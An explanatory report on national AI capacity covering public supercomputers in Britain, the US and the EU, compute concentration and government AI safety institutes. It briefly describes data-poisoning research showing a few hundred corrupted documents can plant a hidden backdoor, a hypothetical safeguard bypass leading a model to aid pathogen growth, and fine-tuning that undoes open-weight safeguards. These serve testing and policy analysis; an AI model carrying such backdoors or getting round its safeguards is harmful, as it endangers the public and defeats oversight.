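# National AI Capacity: Public Computing, Government Model Testing and AI Safety Institutes

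## What national AI capacity consists of

National AI capacity is a government's own ability to use, examine and control advanced artificial intelligence. Governments are building it in three ways. They buy or subsidise computers powerful enough to train and run AI models. They set up public bodies to test private companies' models. A few have also passed laws that let officials demand information from a developer, order changes to a model or impose a fine. A state may have any one of these without the others. For example, it may own a large computer but have no staff who know how to test a model, or it may have excellent testers with no right to see the models they want to test.

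Companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the top-ranked AI models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, last updated in August 2026. For most governments, a frontier model (one of the most capable general models at a given time) is therefore a foreign company's product.

### Clusters, training and running a model

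An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the parameters. Software feeds the model enormous quantities of text or other data, measures how far each output is from the right one, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process. Running the finished model calculates answers to users' requests without changing the parameters. One request takes very little arithmetic compared with a training run, but a popular model receives a great many requests.

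Both jobs consist of simple calculations that can run in parallel, which suits the graphics processing unit (GPU). GPUs were originally made for drawing images, but people now use the name loosely for any AI accelerator chip. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. Analysts count it in chips, often converted into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. Analysts also count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

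A GPU cluster is a site where thousands of GPUs work as one machine. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia cabinet, which is a little over two metres tall and holds 72 GPUs. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre, so liquid must carry the heat away through metal plates on the chips. Electricity therefore limits where large clusters can be built. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of American power generation and about 90 per cent of Britain's.

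Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the largest cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 GPUs, $7 billion of hardware and a theoretical speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Training runs reach about 40 per cent of theoretical speed on average. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, an xAI model, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On those figures, Colossus would need about 72 days to train Grok 4. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22 per cent of Colossus's speed. It would need almost eleven months, during which the scientists who normally use it would have no access.

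The gap also widens quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost roughly doubled each year. At that rate, a public machine that matched the leader on its opening day would be about a sixth as fast as the leader two years later. Public compute is still useful, because most work in universities and ministries needs far less computing than a frontier training run. Many governments that want their own model start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and train it a little further on local data. CNAS notes that this costs a fraction of what it takes to build a model from scratch.

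### Where the compute is

CNAS opens its index by stating that 90 per cent of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, writes that the United States controls 75 per cent of global AI compute and China 15 per cent. These are almost certainly the same estimate. CNAS cites Epoch AI, which in May 2025 put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 per cent, and CNAS has added the two together. The combined figure suits an index about what every other country lacks, but it hides the fact that the United States has five times as much compute as China. CSET has reason to keep the shares separate because it compares how individual countries, including the two leaders, proceed.

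CSET's verb is open to question because the underlying dataset records the country where a cluster is located. Pilz and colleagues, who compiled the dataset, point out that a company based elsewhere may own the cluster and that customers anywhere may rent time on it. They also estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Within that sample, the United States had the equivalent of 850,000 H100 chips in March 2025, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000. Federal Reserve staff, in a 2026 publication, treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because so much of China's computing is hidden.

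A newer measurement uses customs records and domestic production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two methods give nearly the same American share, which is some reason to trust it. The Chinese share is much less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

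Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the share of AI supercomputer performance owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025. The true fall may be steeper, because public owners announce their machines more readily than companies do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A government that buys 10,000 H100s adds less than 0.1 per cent to that.

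### Sovereign AI and its motives

Governments often describe their spending on AI as a pursuit of sovereign AI. In the narrow sense, this means an effort to secure computing, models or data under a state's own control, but definitions differ. CNAS's index counts projects that have government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. It therefore covers supercomputers but not testing institutes or AI laws.

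CSET uses a broader definition that includes energy, chips, infrastructure, models, applications, talent, capital, research, governance and security. It mainly argues that sovereignty is a matter of degree. A country may control its data and language models while importing every chip, as India largely does, and CSET calls this "partial sovereignty". *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London-based institute Chatham House, gives the broadest definition of the three. It defines a country as having sovereign AI to the extent that it can "influence, develop and deploy AI" to suit its own interests. Because this definition includes influence, it covers a government that regulates AI well but builds none.

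The three largely agree on motives. All three cite security, which for American allies includes a worry about American law. Chatham House points to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities compel companies headquartered in America to hand over data they store abroad. The Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that such claims put the country's data sovereignty at risk. Economic growth is the other common motive. Canada presents its public supercomputers as a driver of growth, and Japan hopes AI will make up for a shrinking workforce. CSET lists advancing research under national interest, alongside security and prosperity. Governments also want models that handle their own languages well, and many want to depend less on foreign suppliers. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China aim to dominate frontier AI.

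Of the motives for building public computers, reducing dependence on other countries is the one they serve least well. CNAS tracked 185 projects as of June 2026, 59 per cent of them infrastructure. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company. Nvidia alone supplies the GPUs for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. A state that builds a data centre to escape American cloud companies still depends on American companies for chips, although a foreign cloud company can no longer switch off its access or set the price each month. Chatham House judges full self-sufficiency impossible even for the two leaders, and the CNAS figures are consistent with that judgement.

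Investment is also concentrated in fewer countries than the announcements are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that CNAS could find, although its totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

### Evaluations and the first safety institutes

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Kore and Dhawan describe four kinds in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Automated tests give a model large numbers of set tasks and score its answers. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to make the model produce something harmful. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help, which matters for tasks such as planning a cyberattack. Agent evaluations test systems that can act with some autonomy, such as a model that operates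 a computer.

A good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Kore and Dhawan relay objections from Davies, Strait and Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that a developer can train a model on the test questions, and that a small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so results for one version may not hold for the next. A bad result is stronger evidence, because testers who have seen a model do something dangerous know that it can. If they fail to draw out an ability, they may only have failed to try the right approach.

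Governments began setting up bodies for this work in 2023. That April the British government created a taskforce on the largest AI models, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then obtained promises from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let it examine models before release. In November Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reported that participants agreed on a shared ambition to invest in public testing capacity. On 2 November the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. By February 2024 the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute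 (AISI), had reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating models before their developers release them.

The United States announced its own institute in the same month as the summit, and Japan followed in early 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link such bodies in an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Kore and Dhawan report that safety had shrunk to a side event by the Paris summit of February 2025.

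The institutes grew out of companies' promises to a prime minister and declarations between governments, and no legislature had given them authority over developers. This is partly why most still work through voluntary agreements, under which companies give them access without being legally required to.

### What a public body can do with a finding

Public bodies that deal with AI can research and test, advise the government, write standards, compel disclosure or access, and order changes or impose penalties. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly distinguishes between safety research, setting standards, and monitoring compliance through audits and licences for global bodies. The early safety institutes kept to functions that don't involve compulsion. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies their priorities as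 research, standards and cooperation, with evaluation as a part of all three.

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A company plans to release a model next Monday. Today, testers discover that phrasing requests in a certain way bypasses its safeguards, and that the model will then correct a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous pathogen.

Testers at a body that only does research and testing can repeat the experiment, measure how often the trick works and give the details to the company's engineers. They may also spend the week helping to fix the problem. This help is valuable if the company wants a fix, but the testers cannot stop the company from releasing the model on Monday as planned.

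When an AI safety institute has an advisory role, ministers decide how to act on its advice. They can telephone the developer's chief executive, alert firms that sell synthetic DNA, or keep the model out of government departments, but they can use only the powers they already hold.

A week is too short to write a standard, but over the following year officials could turn the discovery into a test that every later model should pass, and customers or insurers could start asking for the result. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes suit this work because they have technical staff and are part of government. Compliance with the standard would still be voluntary until a law or contract required it.

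With a legal power to compel disclosure or access, officials could demand the company's own test results, a copy of the model without its safeguards and the record of any earlier warning. That power would matter most if the company had found the flaw itself and kept quiet. It would let the government learn by Monday what the company knows, without delaying the release.

The government needs the fifth function, the authority to order changes or impose penalties, to hold the model back against the company's wishes. Even with that authority, a week may be too short, because an order has to rest on evidence that would survive a court challenge. A fine imposed months later mainly influences the next company. If the model is open-weight, users may have copied it thousands of times by Monday evening, and an order to the developer would not affect those copies.

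Among the bodies that now do this work, AISI tests and advises, the American centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology tests under voluntary agreements, and the European Commission's AI Office can fine developers. Each needs people who can produce findings, because a regulator without testers would have had nothing to act on in the invented case. They need public computers in fewer cases. Testers can often query a model on the developer's machines, but to examine an open-weight model without the developer's help, they need GPUs that they own or rent.

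## Public AI computers in Britain and the United States

British testers can get such GPUs from the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a small group of government-funded supercomputers that researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set it up, and by September 2026 it had passed to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The United States has a similar but looser arrangement, the National AI Research Resource. Its Energy Department also has far larger machines, which it began linking for AI work in late 2025 under the name Genesis Mission.

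### Isambard-AI and the Cambridge machines

Most of AIRR's capacity is in one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with an ordinary processor, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Four chips make up a node, which works as one computer, and fast cables connect the 1,362 nodes. The machine fits into what look like four large shipping containers. Its liquid cooling adds only about 6 per cent to its energy use, whereas air cooling can nearly double a supercomputer's energy use. STFC, a public research council, published design slides in 2023 that put the operating power at about 5 megawatts.

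The government spent £225 million on the machine, part of a £300 million package for AIRR, according to Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer*. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the supercomputing centre, values the chips at about £25,000 each in the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. At that price, the chips make up about £136 million, or three-fifths, of the machine's cost. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the system, and a university team of around 35 people runs it. The department and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, decide who may use it. The project went from funding to full operation in less than two years, reaching that stage in mid-2025. Such projects usually take three to five years.

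The second site is Cambridge. Its first AIRR machine, Dawn, had 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Dawn supported more than 350 research projects before Zenith replaced it in 2026, Cambridge University Hospitals reported. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) puts the price of the upgrade at £36 million. Each Zenith node has eight AMD GPUs and two processors, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, and TOP500, the international ranking of supercomputers, lists 156,672 cores. These figures suggest that Zenith has 72 nodes, and therefore 576 GPUs, if TOP500 counts the computing units inside each GPU as cores.

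Ownership differs from machine to machine. ITPro reported that DSIT and UKRI funded Zenith, while the UK Atomic Energy Authority owns Sunrise, a neighbouring Cambridge computer for fusion research that the university operates. UKRI will own the national supercomputer now under construction in Edinburgh. Ownership matters less to users than who writes the access rules, which for AIRR is DSIT.

### How large a model Isambard-AI could train

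Officials usually describe Isambard-AI as a machine of 21 "AI exaFLOPS", or 21 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, in *Isambard-AI*, specify that this counts calculations on 8-bit numbers, which are quick but coarse. Divided among the chips, it comes to almost 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. To reach that figure Nvidia also assumes a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. With 16-bit numbers, which developers have used for most large training runs, and without the shortcut, each chip manages about 10¹⁵. At the average 40 per cent of theoretical speed, the useful speed of the whole machine is:

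5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53 days at that speed, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about a year and a half. Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take more than seven years. Training in 8-bit numbers could at best halve these times. Nobody else could use the machine during a run. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and companies have built larger clusters since, so the biggest runs of late 2026 would probably take even longer on this machine.

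McIntosh-Smith has been more optimistic, telling TechInformed that a latest-generation model "would take us a few weeks", and he is right about some models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model, then among the best open-weight models, took 2.8 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip working for one hour). Its chips had about the same arithmetic speed as those in Isambard-AI, which could supply that many hours in 21 days. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments before the final run, and a team without DeepSeek's engineers would probably need longer. Britain could still train a capable model on a public computer if it gave one project the whole machine for a month or two, but it could not keep up with the largest developers that way.

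### Who gets the time

Isambard-AI can supply at most 47.7 million GPU hours a year (5,448 chips for 8,760 hours). Officials divide these hours among several access routes, and in practice no project gets the whole machine.

| Route | Open to | GPU hours per project | Equivalent in GPUs running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers and companies new to AI supercomputers | 10,000 | 5 for three months |
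| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 9 for three months |
| AI open access call, 2026 | Researchers, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 to 160 for a year |
| Sovereign AI | Selected start-ups | Up to 1 million | 114 for a year |

TechInformed reported that the University of Bristol also keeps about 5 per cent of the machine for its own research, and AISI has a separate allocation.

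The open access call was the main chance for a large academic project to get public computing time in 2026. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU hours, enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. Every applicant had to review up to five rival proposals, and anyone who missed the reviewing deadline had their own proposal rejected. UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers. It gave hours to the top tier first and then to the middle tier, with a partial lottery to choose among proposals of similar quality. Companies also had to pay for part of their projects. For a small firm doing industrial research, free computing could make up no more than 70 per cent of the project's cost.

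Applications closed on 17 July, and the first projects could start about five and a half weeks later, on 24 August. A team that missed the deadline had to wait for another call or try one of the smaller routes, which have no closing date. UKRI makes Gateway hours available as soon as it approves a project, but officials may later pause any user's access for urgent national needs.

Close to 4,000 people used Isambard-AI in its first year, and every call for access drew more requests than it could meet, according to the University of Bristol. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises a milder finding from London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated AIRR for the government. London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities and judged that capacity had been sufficient in the period it studied, though demand was starting to put pressure on it. The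 two accounts can both be true, because London Economics looked at the set-up and first phase of operation, before start-ups began to arrive in numbers. People also tend to ask for more of something that is free, so an oversubscribed call does not show how many hours researchers would have used well.

The start-ups get access through the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million state-backed venture capital fund that the government launched in April 2026 (Horton, 2026, *UK launches £500m ‘Sovereign AI’ fund to scale homegrown tech champions*). The unit invests in British AI companies and can also give them computer time, which they would otherwise have to buy from a cloud provider, often with money raised by selling shares. It announced in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (Sovereign AI, 2026) that more than 200 applicants had requested over 67 million GPU hours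 in three months, equal to about seventeen months of Isambard-AI's entire output. The unit responded by doubling the time on offer. Each award of a million hours takes about 2 per cent of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, so until new machines open, more time for start-ups means less for other users.

### Are academic shares too small to matter?

The largest award in the open access call, 1.4 million GPU hours, amounts to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a fifth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run and 0.4 per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4. DSIT itself criticised the old way of sharing out public computers in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a plan for the rest of the decade. It found that researchers had limited their ambitions to fit the computing time they could get, and that managers had cared more about keeping machines busy than about results. DSIT wrote that AIRR would be open to everyone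 but that "capacity will not be spread thinly", and its new policy is to make fewer, larger awards.

There is also a good case for small awards, because some findings that matter to every developer don't require a frontier-sized training run. In a study published in October 2025, which used Isambard-AI, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to find out how many corrupted documents an attacker must slip into a model's training data to give it a hidden flaw. A few hundred were enough, far fewer than the researchers had expected, and the number barely rose as the models grew. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 14,000 GPU hours. The smallest award in the open access call would cover training three such models.

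Users are also satisfied. About two-fifths of those surveyed by London Economics reported that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of applying. This is weaker evidence, since they were rating something they had received free and might want again. The complaint about small shares is correct if the goal is for universities to build rivals to commercial frontier models, but a few hundred GPUs for some weeks can be enough to study how models learn and fail.

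It is harder to establish how much of the country's need AIRR meets. According to Salmon, Technopolis, another consultancy working for the government, estimated that national facilities supply about 15 per cent of the advanced computing that Britain now demands, but acknowledged that its survey probably over-represents the users of those facilities. Technopolis also put total demand at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year. That is inconsistent with the 15 per cent estimate, because Isambard-AI's 47.7 million hours would be little more than 0.1 per cent of the total. The total is also doubtful, because supplying 33 billion hours a year would take 3.8 million H100s running day and night, over a fifth of the world capacity that Stanford HAI reported. DSIT's statement that public machines will make up only a small share of British compute is safer.

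### Twenty times larger by 2030

In its July 2025 roadmap, the government promised to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. Most of the increase is still to come. If Zenith has 576 GPUs, it would add about 6 AI exaFLOPS on the same 8-bit measure, based on AMD's specifications, bringing AIRR to around 27 in late 2026.

The largest planned addition is a £750 million machine that the prime minister announced in June 2026. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invited universities and other research bodies to offer a site, the first part should open in early 2028 and draw up to 10 megawatts. The second should follow in the financial year 2029/30 and bring the total to 20 to 30 megawatts. DSIT intends to spend £350 million on the data centre and hardware from established suppliers. The other £400 million is for newer chips that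 specialise in running models, including £150 million that DSIT would commit in advance to encourage their makers. Offers closed on 10 August, after which the minister had to choose a host. DSIT planned to control access whichever site won.

The other main part of the expansion is a cloud service. In February 2026, DSIT gave notice of a contract worth up to £250 million, including tax, for a single supplier to add rented computing to AIRR. Together with Zenith and the £750 million machine, this comes to almost exactly the promised £1 billion.

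The target looks possible but late. Isambard-AI delivers about 4 AI exaFLOPS per megawatt. To reach 420 AI exaFLOPS without the cloud, the new machine would have to deliver about 13 per megawatt, roughly three times as many. Chips several years newer might well do that. DSIT could also reach the target more easily by counting operations on 4-bit numbers, because its definition of an exaFLOP does not fix the precision. If the expansion goes to plan and all of AIRR were one machine, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four and a half months, though by then that model would be about five years old.

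Another £750 million British project, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, is separate from AIRR and will serve scientific modelling as well as AI. EPCC's *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) reported that construction on the site began in June 2026. DSIT had planned in its roadmap for the machine to open in 2027.

### The American machines

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computers owned by other organisations. Congress asked for a plan in 2020, and the task force it created proposed a national programme costing $2.6 billion over six years in its final report in January 2023. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, opened a much smaller pilot in January 2024. The pilot combines computing time on machines that federal agencies had already paid for and resources donated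 by companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in cloud computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. An American researcher who applies to NAIRR may therefore use a university's machine, a national laboratory's machine or a company's cloud, each of which remains under its owner's control.

President Trump's administration supported a "lean" permanent version of NAIRR in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. NSF then offered up to $35 million for an operations centre. The money covers coordination, and others must supply the chips. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023, and again in 2025, to make NAIRR permanent by law.

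The Energy Department starts from a much stronger position because it has spent decades buying supercomputers for nuclear weapons work and open science. On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which directed the department to combine its computers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. Officials had 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. The order could not fund the work, because only Congress can appropriate money.

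The federal government owns the department's national laboratories, and contractors run almost all of them. Argonne, for example, is managed by a company that the University of Chicago controls. Companies are also helping to provide some of the newest computers. In October 2025 the department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help it build Solstice, a machine at Argonne with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and another called Equinox with 10,000. It also announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two computers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A department official told Reuters that month that the government would host the AMD machines, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and the two sides would share the computing power.

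On the assumptions used for Isambard-AI, and with each Blackwell chip a little over twice as fast as Isambard-AI's chips, Solstice could complete a run the size of Grok 4 in about two months. The department would have to clear other users off the machine for that time, which it might not do. If the partners build Solstice as announced, the American government will have a machine in the same class as the largest commercial cluster of early 2025, something no British plan offers.

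### What testers do with computers

The roadmap guarantees the AI Security Institute (AISI) a dedicated share of AIRR, which AISI divides among its own projects. On its website, AISI describes this as priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the national supercomputing programme. That figure is the price of the programmes as a whole, much of which is not yet built, and AISI's share is worth far less.

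The simplest use of these computers is to run open-weight models. A model must fit into memory to run. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Isambard-AI node has 864 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two of the 1,362 nodes. Once it is running, testers can ask it anything without a company's permission or monitoring. The AI Security Institute has used tests of hacking skill to compare leading open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private.

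Owning the computer matters more once testers start to change the model. A developer may train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, or leave dangerous material out of its training data, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further. To learn whether a safeguard would survive, testers have to train the model further themselves, as an attacker would. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published such a study of open-weight models that work with proteins. The institute found that leaving hazardous data out of the training was an effective safeguard, but that further training could sometimes undo it.

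Testers also need to run each test many times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing it fail in 1,000 attempts, and needs about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Testers have to repeat this for each dangerous task, each way of phrasing the request and each version of the model, and a single attempt by an AI agent may run for hours. Safety research requires further computing, since researchers often have to train many small models that differ in only one respect, as in the study of corrupted documents.

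Public computers do not give a government access to a closed model, because the model's parameters are stored on the developer's own servers. When AISI sends such a model a question, the developer's or its cloud provider's chips calculate the answer, and Isambard-AI contributes almost nothing. A government also could not recreate the model by spending enough on GPUs, because it would lack the developer's data and methods. It would end up with a different model, and test results from that model would not apply to the original. AISI accordingly lists its early access to companies' models as a separate asset from its computing, and that access depends on the companies' cooperation.

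AISI compared the hacking skills of AI models and found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government with only its own computers could therefore examine that level of skill in detail, but only months after the closed models came out.

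## The European Union's AI factories and gigafactories

EU countries pool their money for the largest public computers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg that dates from 2018. Britain and the United States each buy their own. The European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members govern EuroHPC, according to its *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a presentation for possible bidders. EuroHPC gets €4.1 billion from three EU programmes, and national governments match the EU's contributions.

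EuroHPC supports two kinds of AI site. An AI factory is a supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. A gigafactory would be a much larger site, with about 100,000 advanced processors in the biggest version. A group of companies would build, own and run it, and the EU and national governments would agree in advance to buy some of its computing time. The 19 AI factories represent a total investment of €2.6 billion. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission estimates a single gigafactory would need at least €4–5 billion. The AI Office, which supervises AI models, is a separate body with separate funds.

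### The factories and their machines

The factories are in 16 countries, and 13 smaller "antennas" give companies elsewhere support and remote access. Five factories can already offer time on a large EuroHPC machine.

| Factory | Main machine | GPUs | Planned addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jülich, Germany | JUPITER | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | JARVIS, for running models |
| Bologna, Italy | Leonardo | About 13,800 Nvidia A100 | A new AI supercomputer |
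| Kajaani, Finland | LUMI | About 11,900 AMD MI250X | LUMI-AI |
| Barcelona, Spain | MareNostrum 5 | About 4,500 Nvidia H100 | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 systems |
| Luxembourg | MeluXina | 800 Nvidia A100 | MeluXina-AI |

JUPITER uses the same type of chip as Isambard-AI and has more than four times as many. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries* reports that the Barcelona expansion should deliver about 20 exaFLOPS for training. That would put it close to Isambard-AI if both figures use the same precision.

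Several other factories opened before their machines existed. In spring 2026, EuroHPC was still looking for suppliers, with deadlines in March for the Luxembourg machine and in April for the Austrian and Dutch ones. It has also awarded a €290 million supercomputer contract to a group led by the Italian company E4, according to TED (2026), the EU's register of public contracts. CNAS lists Spain's $97 million factory for health research in Galicia as still in development. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) included France's Alice Recoque among 12 supercomputers already deployed, but EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gave its arrival date as 2027.

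Researchers, companies and public bodies across Europe can apply for computing time through EuroHPC's access calls. Start-ups and other small companies get free technical support and can get free computing time for innovation projects. They can choose a short trial, a quick route for up to 50,000 GPU hours or a competitive call for larger projects. These terms resemble Britain's, except that an applicant in one country can use a machine in another.

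### From InvestAI to the call for bids

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It aimed to raise €200 billion of investment in AI, including €20 billion for four or five gigafactories. The Commission proposed a fund in which public money would reduce the risk for other investors, although Nandlall, like many people, calls the €20 billion public money in *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints*. Under the 2026 plan, private investors are expected to provide €20 billion, and the public share is up to €10 billion.

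An informal call for interest in 2025 drew 76 non-binding gigafactory proposals from 16 member states. EuroHPC could not fund gigafactories until Council Regulation 2026/150 came into force on 20 January 2026. The EU may now contribute up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the host country must contribute at least as much. Together they can cover about a third of the equipment cost. EuroHPC's contribution does not cover the building.

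The regulation allowed the EU and host countries either to pay upfront or to promise to buy computing time. EuroHPC JU had planned to let each group of bidders choose, according to its FAQ, but it had settled on buying time before the call opened on 30 July. The earliest planned date for the call had been February 2026. By 30 July, eighteen member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website.

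Bidders can compete for one of two sizes of site. EuroHPC counted processors in H100 equivalents in its June presentation, so a newer chip would count as more than one H100.

| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Processors in phase one | At least 25,000 | At least 40,000 |
| Processors in phase two | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
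| EU money per site, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The first deadline was 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the Commission had extended the deadline by three weeks, to 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for large contracts often submit at the last moment. The next delay, announced on 5 November, was more revealing. EuroHPC moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 because, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), some governments still had to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. It kept the Lot 2 deadline of 3 December.

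As of 5 December 2026, bidding for the large sites has closed, bidding for the medium ones is still open, and EuroHPC has not selected any winners. It is not yet clear who bid for Lot 2. The day after the Lot 2 deadline, *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that the telecoms company Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos had left a bidding group led by the German builder Hochtief.

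### Announced, committed and spent

The announced total of €30 billion assumes that all seven sites go ahead at full size. The EU would contribute €5 billion, national governments another €5 billion, and private companies would have to provide the remaining €20 billion.

On the EU side, only the €1 billion for phase one is secure, made up of four awards of €100 million and three of €200 million. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states have not yet agreed. Participating countries must add at least €1 billion to phase one, but the November extension shows that not all of that money was firm. Portugal has offered up to €200 million towards computing time at a site in Sines, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

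No public money has gone to a gigafactory yet, because there are no contracts. EuroHPC plans to pay operators every three months for computing time they have already delivered. Most of the public money would therefore reach them from 2028 onwards, and they would first need to borrow or raise the money for construction.

### What one gigafactory would cost

The cost of a site depends heavily on what "100,000 processors" means. A group could meet EuroHPC's minimum with 100,000 H100s, or with about 44,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which each do roughly 2.25 times as much arithmetic as an H100. It could also buy 100,000 Blackwells and exceed the minimum.

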